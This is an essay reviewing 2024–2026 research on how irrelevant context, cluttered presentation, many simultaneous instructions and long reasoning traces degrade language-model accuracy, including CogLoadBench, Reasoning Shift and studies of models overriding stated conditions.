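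Two other papers test input length separately from the amount of work. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models handled many small items in one request. With the number of items fixed, success rates stayed about the same when each item was padded until the input was more than twice as long. *CURATOR* (2026) reports that a model got worse at telling supporting passages from others as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 128, but that adding 14,000 tokens of padding at 128 candidates caused no further decline. That test had only 15 questions. In contrast, *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while keeping the evidence constant, and reports declines in line with those of Du and colleagues.

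### Shorter reasoning about the same problem

Most of these tests gave models little or no chance to reason before answering. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) studied models that write long reasoning traces, and measured both trace length and answer accuracy.

They gave each model the same problems in four conditions. In the first, the problem was alone. In the second, it came after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data. In the third, it was the second message in a chat, after an unrelated problem. In the fourth, the model received two independent problems in one message and had to solve both. These are the results on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets:

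| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a chat | Two at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
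| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |

Every model reasoned less when its context contained anything besides the problem, except Kimi in the chat condition. After a passage of Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as much and its accuracy fell 9.8 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points, or ten problems out of 400, which could be chance. Accuracy usually fell most when the model had two problems to solve, but solving two problems is also more work, so that drop is weaker evidence about the effect of surrounding text.

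Shorter reasoning didn't always lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in the study, 74%, when it answered graduate-level science questions as the second message in a chat. Its accuracy went from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing reasoning was evidently unnecessary. When the same questions followed Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. When programming problems followed Shakespeare text, it wrote a third less and its accuracy fell by one point.

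The losses depend partly on difficulty. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each and found that the losses were concentrated in the medium and hard ones. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern, since clutter should matter most when the problem is already demanding. But a much simpler account also predicts it, in which the first answer to a hard problem is often wrong and a second look helps.

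### What the models left out

To find out which part of the reasoning had disappeared, the researchers found where in each trace the model first stated a candidate answer. On a set of easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached that point after an average of 797 tokens when given the problem alone and 698 when the problem followed irrelevant text. The part after the first answer, where a model typically goes back over its work, shrank much more, by 36%.

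A model might check its work less only because its earlier reasoning had gone differently, so the researchers ran a resampling test that kept the earlier reasoning identical. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B rewrite them with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a second check also became rarer. For example, "Wait" appeared in 11% of the continuations with no irrelevant text and 5% of those with 16,000 tokens of it.

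In one trace, the model had correctly worked out that 196 has nine divisors. It then wrote that it would check once more when there was no irrelevant text, but gave its final answer when there were 16,000 tokens of it.

The test is well designed, but the result is weaker in other models. Gemma 4 31B wrote its Long Input traces after a passage of Shakespeare, which shortened its reasoning overall. Yet it ended those traces 16.1% of the time whether or not the Shakespeare was present. An earlier exchange in the chat did make it stop sooner, 32.9% of the time. So early stopping in the final 64 tokens doesn't fully explain why traces get shorter.

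The same unfinished reasoning also drew higher confidence ratings when irrelevant text was present. Qwen3-32B gave its top rating to 41% of its Shakespeare traces without the Shakespeare text and to 85% with 16,000 tokens of it. The difference was much smaller, 82% against 90%, when the researchers asked for a number instead of a verbal rating.

### Is this overload?

The traces contain little sign that the model had trouble handling the amount of material. Rodionov and colleagues found only a few references to Shakespeare in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, nearly all dismissive. During a geometry problem, the model mentioned that Coriolanus becomes consul and goes into exile, wrote that this had nothing to do with geometry, and continued solving the problem.

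The added text is also too short for the model to be running out of room in its context window. A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, although the model can take in many thousands. The text did not have to be out of place to have this effect, since mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened the reasoning on olympiad problems about as much as Shakespeare did.

"Overload" is therefore a misleading name for most of this behavior. A model that interprets the task correctly and reaches its first answer at about the usual point, but then skips the checking, is stopping too early. It can make that mistake without being overloaded.

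Two further experiments suggest that stopping early isn't the whole problem. In the first, the researchers took reasoning traces written for olympiad problems with Shakespeare in the prompt, and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy was 68.3% when Shakespeare stayed in the prompt for this check and 71.8% when it was removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. So the irrelevant text made checking less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching only 69.3% with the text removed, against 74.5% on the problems alone. Its original reasoning may already have gone wrong in ways that the check didn't catch.

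In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text added. Afterwards its traces were almost as long with 32,000 irrelevant tokens as without them. The irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training. These small differences suggest that a model can learn to produce checking steps without getting their full benefit. Asking for maximum effort raised accuracy after Shakespeare text by about 3 or 4 points for Qwen and Gemma, but gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse, and its traces were still about half as long as they were without the Shakespeare text.

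Irrelevant text may shorten the strongest models' reasoning less. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also measured reasoning at high effort, where irrelevant text cut gpt-oss-120b's average trace from 2,041 tokens to 1,631 but GPT-5.5's only from 522 to 516. GPT-5.5's traces were already so short that it may have had few checks to drop.

Models from late 2026 still stop too early on some long inputs. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers and their references, and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered no. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching before they reach the answer. A higher reasoning setting didn't reliably help. But the length of the chain mattered more than the length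 of the input. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Because even the shortest of these inputs was 200,000 tokens long, the comparison can't show whether the same models would follow the same chain to its end in a one-page input.

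## Does the way a problem is presented matter, apart from its length?

Presentation matters apart from length, at least for small models. When Gupta and colleagues scattered the sentences of simple maths problems among those of nine others, the average accuracy of five models fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. The prompts contained the same ten problems before and after the shuffling, so length can't explain the drop. But some of the changes in their test also gave the models more to work out, and those are harder to count as changes in presentation.

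### Five changes to the same problem

Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three kinds of problem. The mathematics problems require keeping a running total. For example, Julia has 276 tarts, gives away 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10, which leaves her with 241. In contextual reasoning, the model follows a five-step chain of made-up names (the sediment Wesalu forms Wigaha, which becomes Huna, and so on) and identifies where the chain began. In the analogies, it infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new code. One such rule is to put an exclamation mark in front of the code.

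The researchers made 200 base problems of each kind for every factor they tested, and wrote versions of each with the same question and answer. The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B. Unless the number of distractors was the thing being tested, a prompt held ten problems, or five for the analogies, and repeated the question that counted at the end. These are the average scores before and after each change:

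| Change | Example | Mathematics | Contextual reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 49 other problems instead of none (19 for analogies) | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| More similar distractors | Beside Julia's scones, Julia's cookies instead of Gavin's catches | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Secondary task | Also count how often "the" appears | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
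| Scattered sentences | Step 2 of one problem, then step 4 of another | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| Element left to infer | "The latter" instead of "Rodipu" | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Secondary tasks lowered scores the least. Multiplying 34 by 26 lowered them by about 3 points in both mathematics and contextual reasoning. Remembering the words "TIGER, RED, JULY" did not change the mathematics average, but only because Llama's score rose by 14.5 points while the other four models' scores fell by 1 to 6 points. The word task is a weak test of load because a model can copy the words from the prompt.

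Other secondary demands can reduce accuracy far more. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test by Mittal in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, fell from 93% to 27% when its answer also had to meet a requirement about form.

Shuffling the sentences within each problem lowered mathematics scores by 13.2 points, and mixing them across problems lowered scores by another 21. The sentences kept their labels, such as 1.2 and 2.4, so a model could in principle have sorted them back into order. In a running total like Julia's, the order of the additions and subtractions doesn't even affect the answer. The contrast with the effect of length was clearest for Qwen3-14B, which lost 1.5 points when 49 intact problems surrounded the right one and 33 points when the sentences of only ten problems were mixed together.

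The analogy scores are hard to interpret. The prompt names the three rules that could apply, so picking one at random would give about 33%, but the models scored 21.0% with similar distractors, which have the same subject and a different rule. If some geography examples add an exclamation mark and others add a hash sign, it isn't obvious which rule a new geography pair should follow, and the prompt template tells the model to ignore the numbered labels when inferring the rule. Some of these problems may have no single right answer, so the other two kinds of problem deserve more weight.

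### Irrelevant details in word problems

A problem can also contain a distractor. For example, a question about how many apples Amy has left might mention that her brother is 12. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a test called GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues made in 2023 by adding plausible but irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that such additions can lower accuracy substantially.

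*DAGGER* (2026) reports a similar test in Bengali. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did much better overall, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as many tokens as the standard models. The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to a related person or thing, which fits the CogLoadBench result that information about Julia's cookies interferes with a problem about her scones.

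*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured how much attention a small Qwen reasoning model gave to irrelevant details, and found much more when the model went on to answer wrongly. This is consistent with the details distracting the model, but the model might also attend to them more when its reasoning has already gone wrong for some other reason.

Most of these figures come from small models, and larger ones are probably affected less. In CogLoadBench, similar distractors lowered Llama3.1-8B's mathematics score by 15.5 points and Qwen3-14B's by only 1.5. GPT-5.5's average scores barely changed when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put thousands of made-up words before a question, but made-up words are much easier to dismiss than a plausible number.

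### Is an inference part of the presentation?

Replacing a name with a phrase like "the latter" caused the largest drop in contextual reasoning, 36.9 points. Gupta and colleagues count this as a change in presentation because the prompt still determines the answer. The phrase comes immediately after a sentence such as "Yomubu becomes Rodipu", and most people would understand it easily.

But the change does add a step. A model can solve the original chain by matching names, finding the sentence that produces Sexefe, then the one that produces Cixeda, and so on back to the start. When a phrase replaces one of the names, the matching fails and the model has to work out what the phrase refers to. Cognitive load theory would count this extra step as intrinsic load.

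The objection is stronger for the other two kinds of problem. In the mathematics problems, the researchers replaced a name with "the first person mentioned", but the prompt contained ten problems and usually mentioned somebody else first. A model that took the phrase literally would attribute the brownies to the wrong person. In the analogies, the researchers hid the results of all but one of the examples, which left the model with less information.

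A useful check would be to give the model the altered chain alone. If it interpreted "the latter" correctly there and failed only among nine other chains, the surrounding text would be the cause. Here the other chains were present both before and after the change, so the 36.9-point drop is best read as the effect of adding an inference to a crowded prompt. The scattered sentences are better evidence about presentation, because the labels give the original order and no information is missing.

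### Contracts and scientific papers

The researchers also used real documents to test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models. One task was to extract a clause from a contract, and the other was to answer a question about a scientific paper. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 scored 68.5 on contracts when it received only the right paragraph. With 49 random paragraphs from other contracts it scored 40.8, and with 49 similar paragraphs it scored 29.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.0, 53.6 and 40.5 in the same three conditions. The drop from random to similar paragraphs is more relevant here because the number of paragraphs stayed the same. For the papers, making the distractors more similar lowered these two models' scores by only 3 to 5 points.

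These prompts were short, roughly 5,000 words if the other paragraphs were about as long as the right one, so the first drop is surprisingly large. Part of it may be an artifact, because a paragraph from another contract can also contain a good answer to a question about a type of clause. When choosing similar paragraphs, the researchers excluded those that experts had marked as containing the same type of clause, but they don't describe doing this for the random ones.

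### A score for load

Wrong answers don't show why a prompt was difficult, so Gupta and colleagues tried to detect load inside the model before it answers. Their Extraneous Load Score uses activations, the numbers a model computes for each token in each layer. They take 30 measurements of the activations from one pass over the prompt, such as how large and how concentrated they are, and how much they change between layers. For each language model, they trained a small neural network to compute the score from these measurements, using matched prompts for the same problem with the lower-load version labeled 0 and the higher-load version labeled 1.

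They tested the score on problems the network had not seen, checking how often a higher-load prompt scored higher than a lower-load one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score ranked the prompts correctly at least 99.8% of the time for the number of distractors, secondary tasks and scattered sentences, 92.4% for similar distractors, and 70.5% for elements left to infer.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a network can learn to recognize these changes from the text alone, without measuring any strain on the model. A secondary task adds a paragraph of instructions, and scattered sentences have their labels out of order. The score was also weakest on the change that did the most harm in contextual reasoning.

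A stricter test left one factor out of the training and tested the score on it. The score detected extra distractors with 98.9% accuracy and scattered sentences with 75.4%, but for similar distractors, secondary tasks and missing elements its accuracy was between 46% and 58%, close to guessing. This suggests that overload is not a single internal state with several causes, because if it were, a score trained on four of the causes should detect the fifth. Adding four pairs of examples from the missing factor raised average accuracy from 65% to 85%, so the measurements are a good basis for detecting a known kind of clutter.

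The score seems to be separate from difficulty. Making the problems harder lowered accuracy greatly but changed the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load. This test doesn't rule out that the score simply detects crowded or shuffled text, since a detector of such text would give the same result.

The researchers also tried to reduce load directly, a method they call steering. They recalibrated the score to predict lost accuracy, found the direction in the activations along which the score rises, and weakened that component while the model processed the documents. Across 12 combinations of dataset, model and factor, F1 rose by an average of 0.42 points. It rose in nine combinations, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Extra documents had lowered F1 by 13.9 to 29.1 points in the same two Qwen models, and steering recovered between 0.10 and 0.87 points. Only one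 gain, of 1.76 points, was more than twice its standard error, and in that case pushing the activations in a random direction raised F1 by 1.33 points. So the score may pick up a sign of clutter that has little to do with what makes the answers wrong.

### An earlier test with one usable model

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of irrelevant material from the effect of length. The paper's test, the Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, has 200 questions that require combining several facts: 50 about company filings, 100 that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and 50 about new or obscure knowledge. Each prompt contained the necessary passages on their own, padded with neutral text, or mixed with passages from unrelated documents.

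Three of the five models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B, scored 0% in every condition, including the one with no added text. Adapala concludes that the questions were too hard for them, but a fault in the prompts or the scoring seems at least as likely, because these models failed to state even one intermediate fact correctly even though the prompt contained the facts. GPT-4o fell from 65% to 55% with the largest amount of irrelevant material, but many of its outputs stopped before the final answer.

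The remaining model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 85% with no added text, and 82%, 78% and 72% as the irrelevant share of the prompt rose to 20%, 50% and 80%. With neutral padding it scored 82%. This agrees with Yinuo Liu's finding that the content of filler matters more than its length, but one model is weak evidence for a general theory. The gradual decline also doesn't fit Adapala's theory very well, since that theory predicts a sharp drop once relevant and irrelevant tokens together exceed the model's capacity.

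### Many instructions at once

Developers also worry about overloading a model with instructions. The number of instructions is a poor measure of load, because the same model can follow thousands of one kind but fail when given seven of another.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions, and at 150 to 200 words the models were more likely to omit words from the end of the list than from the beginning. By May 2026 the test was too easy for newer models, which included all 500 words, according to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek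 V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but the test's code and data are public.

Some failures at the highest numbers of required terms had causes other than losing track of the terms. GPT-5.5 sometimes responded with the reasonable objection that a coherent report couldn't contain 4,000 required terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

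Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used more varied rules. A model might have to write an essay without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, followed all the rules together less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

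The scoring explains part of the contrast with Arize's result. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, and Vasileva's method would count it as a failure. The kind of rule also matters, because a model can satisfy a required-word rule by including the word once, while a banned letter or an exact word count restricts the entire text.

Much of the collapse also occurs because the success rates for single instructions multiply, as they do in a task with many steps. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o follows a single instruction about the number of sentences 73% of the time, the number of characters 81% of the time and the number of paragraphs 87% of the time. If those failures were independent, it would satisfy all three about 51% of the time, even without any overload. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent.

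The average success rate per rule also fell, from 71% for a rule on its own to 41% in a set of eight, so multiplication doesn't explain everything. This drop looks more like an effect of cognitive load. But the rules all apply to the same essay, so each one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the rest. About 98% of the random sets of twelve had to be discarded because their rules were incompatible. The remaining sets were possible to satisfy, but may well have been harder writing problems.

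Kutomanov avoids this difficulty with rules that can't interfere with each other. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or up to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how many instructions a model can follow at once, though only for one small, old model.

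The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) come from AI agents in real use and average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Models generally did worse as instructions got longer or included more requirements, but longer instructions probably also describe harder tasks.

Layout has less effect than the number of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules as headed lists, plain text, prose or tables. By 80 rules, no model produced a flawless answer in any layout. Counting only flawless answers could hide real differences between layouts, because a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a flawless answer less than 2% of the time.

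Layout mattered when Eliav tested how well models recalled invented facts from long documents. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy varied by 48 points depending on how the same facts were formatted. But no format was always best, and the format that worked best for one model at one length could be the worst for another. A layout can therefore be called high-load only for a particular model at a particular length.

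## Does a model's own long reasoning make it lose hold of what it was told?

Long reasoning sometimes makes a model stop following its instructions, but there is little evidence that the model forgets them. In the clearest failures, it restates the instruction in its reasoning trace and then reasons toward an answer that violates it. Long reasoning also greatly improves performance on hard problems, so cutting it short is a poor general remedy.

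### More steps, more chances to slip

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, found that accuracy rises and then falls as a reasoning trace gets longer. They gave Qwen2.5 models competition maths problems and sampled 60 solutions to each, varying the length as much as they could. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. Harder problems needed more steps.

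For the largest model, solutions of the best length scored up to 40 points higher than the longest ones. That gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best length using the same scores, and some lengths will score well by luck.

Wu and colleagues use sums to explain the curve. The sum 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 contains six additions, which a model can do one at a time in six easy steps or three at a time in two harder ones. Using more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to make a mistake.

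In their formula, the model has to do two things right at each step: set up the next piece of the problem, and solve it. The chance of setting it up wrongly is T/C, where T is the number of additions in the whole problem and C is the hardest problem the model is trained to handle. The chance of solving it wrongly is T/(N × M), where N is the number of steps and M is the model's capability. More steps reduce the second error but not the first. Apart from a constant factor, the chance of a correct final answer is:

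[(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

Suppose the problem has 24 additions, M is 24 and C is 1,200, which gives a 2% chance of setting up any step wrongly.

| Number of steps | Chance of solving each step | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 24% |
| 6 | 83% | 30% |
| 12 | 92% | 28% |
| 24 | 96% | 22% |

Six steps is the best choice here. If M doubles, the best number of steps falls to three and accuracy rises to 54%. If the problem has 48 additions instead, the original model does best with eight steps, though it is right only 7% of the time.

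Accuracy falls here without any forgetting, as it does in any long task made of equally easy steps. An error rate per step that rises as the trace grows would be evidence of overload, but a curve of this shape alone is not.

The formula also doesn't account for error correction. A reasoning model can go back and fix a mistake, so an extra step may reduce the risk of a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues treat checking as one more way of dividing up a task, which seems to understate its value.

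Other work finds a similar pattern but explains it differently. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at some reasoning length across a variety of models and logic tasks. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also finds that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability, but attributes the harm from long traces to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length by treating reasoning as a series of small choices between possible answers. Since several theories predict much the same curve, we can't tell from the curve alone which of them is right.

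### Hard problems draw long traces

Sorting a model's answers by the length of their reasoning traces is a bad way to measure harm from long reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were significantly longer than correct ones. But models write more and make more mistakes on harder problems, so long traces would be associated with wrong answers even if length did no harm.

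One solution is to compare several traces for the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this on maths tests. The shortest trace was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model, and the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

This design holds the question fixed, but a model that makes an error may get stuck and write more, so the error may cause the extra length.

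In a stronger design, researchers set the length of the reasoning themselves. They can ask for a certain amount of reasoning, cut the trace off at a limit, add the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop, or train the model with a cap on length. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on sums worked out in steps of different sizes, and could then tell a model how many additions to do per step. Accuracy still rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, so the effect is real at least for sums.

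Controlling the length of a model's reasoning may itself affect the answer. Cutting the reasoning short may force an answer before the model has worked one out, and adding "Wait" to prolong it may act as a hint that the current answer is wrong.

### Distraction and familiar puzzles

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both designs on nine models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let each model choose its own length and compared the shortest and longest of five traces for each question.

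The tasks were designed to bring out harm from long reasoning, so the results show that such harm can happen but not how often. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K and GSM-IC, models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer.

In their simplest task, the model reads a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest reasoning traces to 30% on its longest. This drop appeared only when R1 chose how long to reason, which suggests that some of those traces were long because the model was already confused.

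OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on this task, though it also wrote shorter reasoning traces. When the researchers used Python code as the irrelevant material and set the amount of reasoning, o3's accuracy improved with more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4's fell to about 80%.

o3 had trouble with questions that resembled familiar puzzles. In one question, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and models often tried to solve that puzzle instead. When the researchers asked for set amounts of reasoning, o3 did better with more irrelevant statements in the prompt, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. If the problem were overload, the extra statements should have made o3 do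 worse.

The reasoning traces from the counting task don't look like forgetting either. Gema and colleagues describe models that got distracted by irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to those details. The models seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. They still had the information about the apple and the orange, but they treated irrelevant details as relevant.

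Something similar happened when models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, even though it made the prompt longer.

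Results on logic puzzles depended on whether the models or the researchers set the amount of reasoning. When models chose, accuracy fell with longer traces in Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1. When the researchers chose, R1 still got worse with more reasoning, but most of o3's changes were within the margin of error, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. I put more weight on a simpler explanation, which is that models reason for longer when an attempt is going badly.

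The longest traces contained a lot of second-guessing, particularly where the model was trying to resolve a contradiction, which often results from an earlier mistake.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six kinds of task on which people do worse when they think aloud. Reasoning consistently hurt the models on three of the six and had mixed effects on the rest. In one task, models saw strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string fitted. GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Guessing would give 50%. One of the tasks where reasoning helped required weighing many features at once, which people find hard because their memory is limited.

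### Instructions about the form of an answer

A model can solve a problem correctly and still break an instruction about how to present the answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a test whose 541 prompts contain rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They tested 14 models with and without a request to reason step by step, and the request lowered the scores of 13. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but the stronger models' scores hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%.

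Reasoning helped models follow some rules, such as producing valid JSON (a strict data format) or using exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when models planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer meant to contain no English. Li and colleagues found that models gave the rules less attention when writing an answer after reasoning.

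For the stronger models, the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length. When the researchers had models review their reasoning and draft answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 92.1%, DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3% and Qwen2.5-7B to 74.3%, all higher than their scores with no reasoning. If length were the main cause of the decline, the added text should have lowered scores further. The review didn't help every model, and the smallest Llama got worse.

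Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested how well models follow instructions while solving maths problems. Their test, MathIF, has 420 problems, each with one to three added rules, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in 50.7% of its answers.

The three models examined by trace length followed the rules less often when their traces were longer. This comparison has the usual flaw of not separating trace length from problem difficulty, and models also followed the rules less often on harder problems. The longest traces may also have hit the 16,384-token limit before the model could write a proper answer.

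The researchers therefore also set the length themselves. They made a small DeepSeek model continue by adding "Wait" between two and eight times, and the share of rules it followed fell steadily as they added more. They also trained the model with different caps on response length. It followed all the rules in 19.0% of its answers with a cap of 1,000 tokens, and in 14.3% with a cap of 8,000. These results are some evidence that length itself does harm, but the difference between the two caps is only 20 answers out of 420, and the intermediate caps didn't produce a steady decline. Average accuracy on separate maths tests was 28.7% with the lower cap and 39.8% with the higher one.

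The best evidence for something like forgetting is that repeating the rules improves compliance. When Fu and colleagues restated them at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The rules may have had less influence after thousands of tokens of mathematics. But a reminder just before the answer would also help a model that had retained the rules but gave them little weight. Even with the reminder, the model broke at least one rule in about 41% of its answers, so distance from the instruction can't be the whole problem.

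### Forgetting a condition and overriding it

In the parcel example, a model might send an evening refrigerated parcel to the front desk because it had forgotten the exception by the time it answered. Or it might have written out the exception correctly and then overridden it, deciding that it must be a mistake because parcels normally go to the desk. The parcel ends up in the same place either way, so a tester has to read the trace to tell forgetting from overriding.

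Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether models override what they are told by changing a condition in well-known problems. One puzzle resembles the famous Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits, but its rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and gave the Fibonacci answer. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

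The researchers used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy for only the responses that did. These are the results on 80 altered puzzles, without and with reasoning:

| Model | Responses that registered the condition | Accuracy among those responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% → 96.3% | 74.3% → 38.3% |
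| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% → 97.4% | 74.2% → 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0% → 97.3% | 66.2% → 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% → 79.7% | 80.0% → 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% → 94.1% | 70.1% → 69.4% |

With reasoning, the Qwen models registered the condition more often and applied it much less often. A failure to take in the prompt does not easily explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no difference, so reasoning doesn't always lead a model to override the condition. The puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, which limits how far the percentages generalize.

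The measure doesn't fully separate the two failures, because a model could register a condition in the first 15 paragraphs and lose track of it much later. Jang and colleagues also found that wrong traces grew more like the solution to the original problem as they went on, which either failure could produce. The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi traces are clearer evidence because the model explicitly argued the condition away. It would help to have the model restate the condition just before it answers.

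One failure type the researchers describe is "interpretation overload", in which a model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts between them. The behavior looks more like misplaced doubt than the shortage of capacity the name suggests. Some doubt is useful, because people make typos and a good assistant should notice them, but an unusual instruction can also look like a mistake.

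Overriding also calls for a different remedy. Instead of repeating the condition, as one would for a model that has forgotten it, the user has to tell the model that the condition is deliberate. Jang and colleagues tried three hints of this kind, including a statement that the problem contained no typos. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. There were only 34 problems, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

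### The same limit helps and harms

Limiting the reasoning worked better than the hints on the altered problems, but it was disastrous on the originals. Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer:

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
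| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

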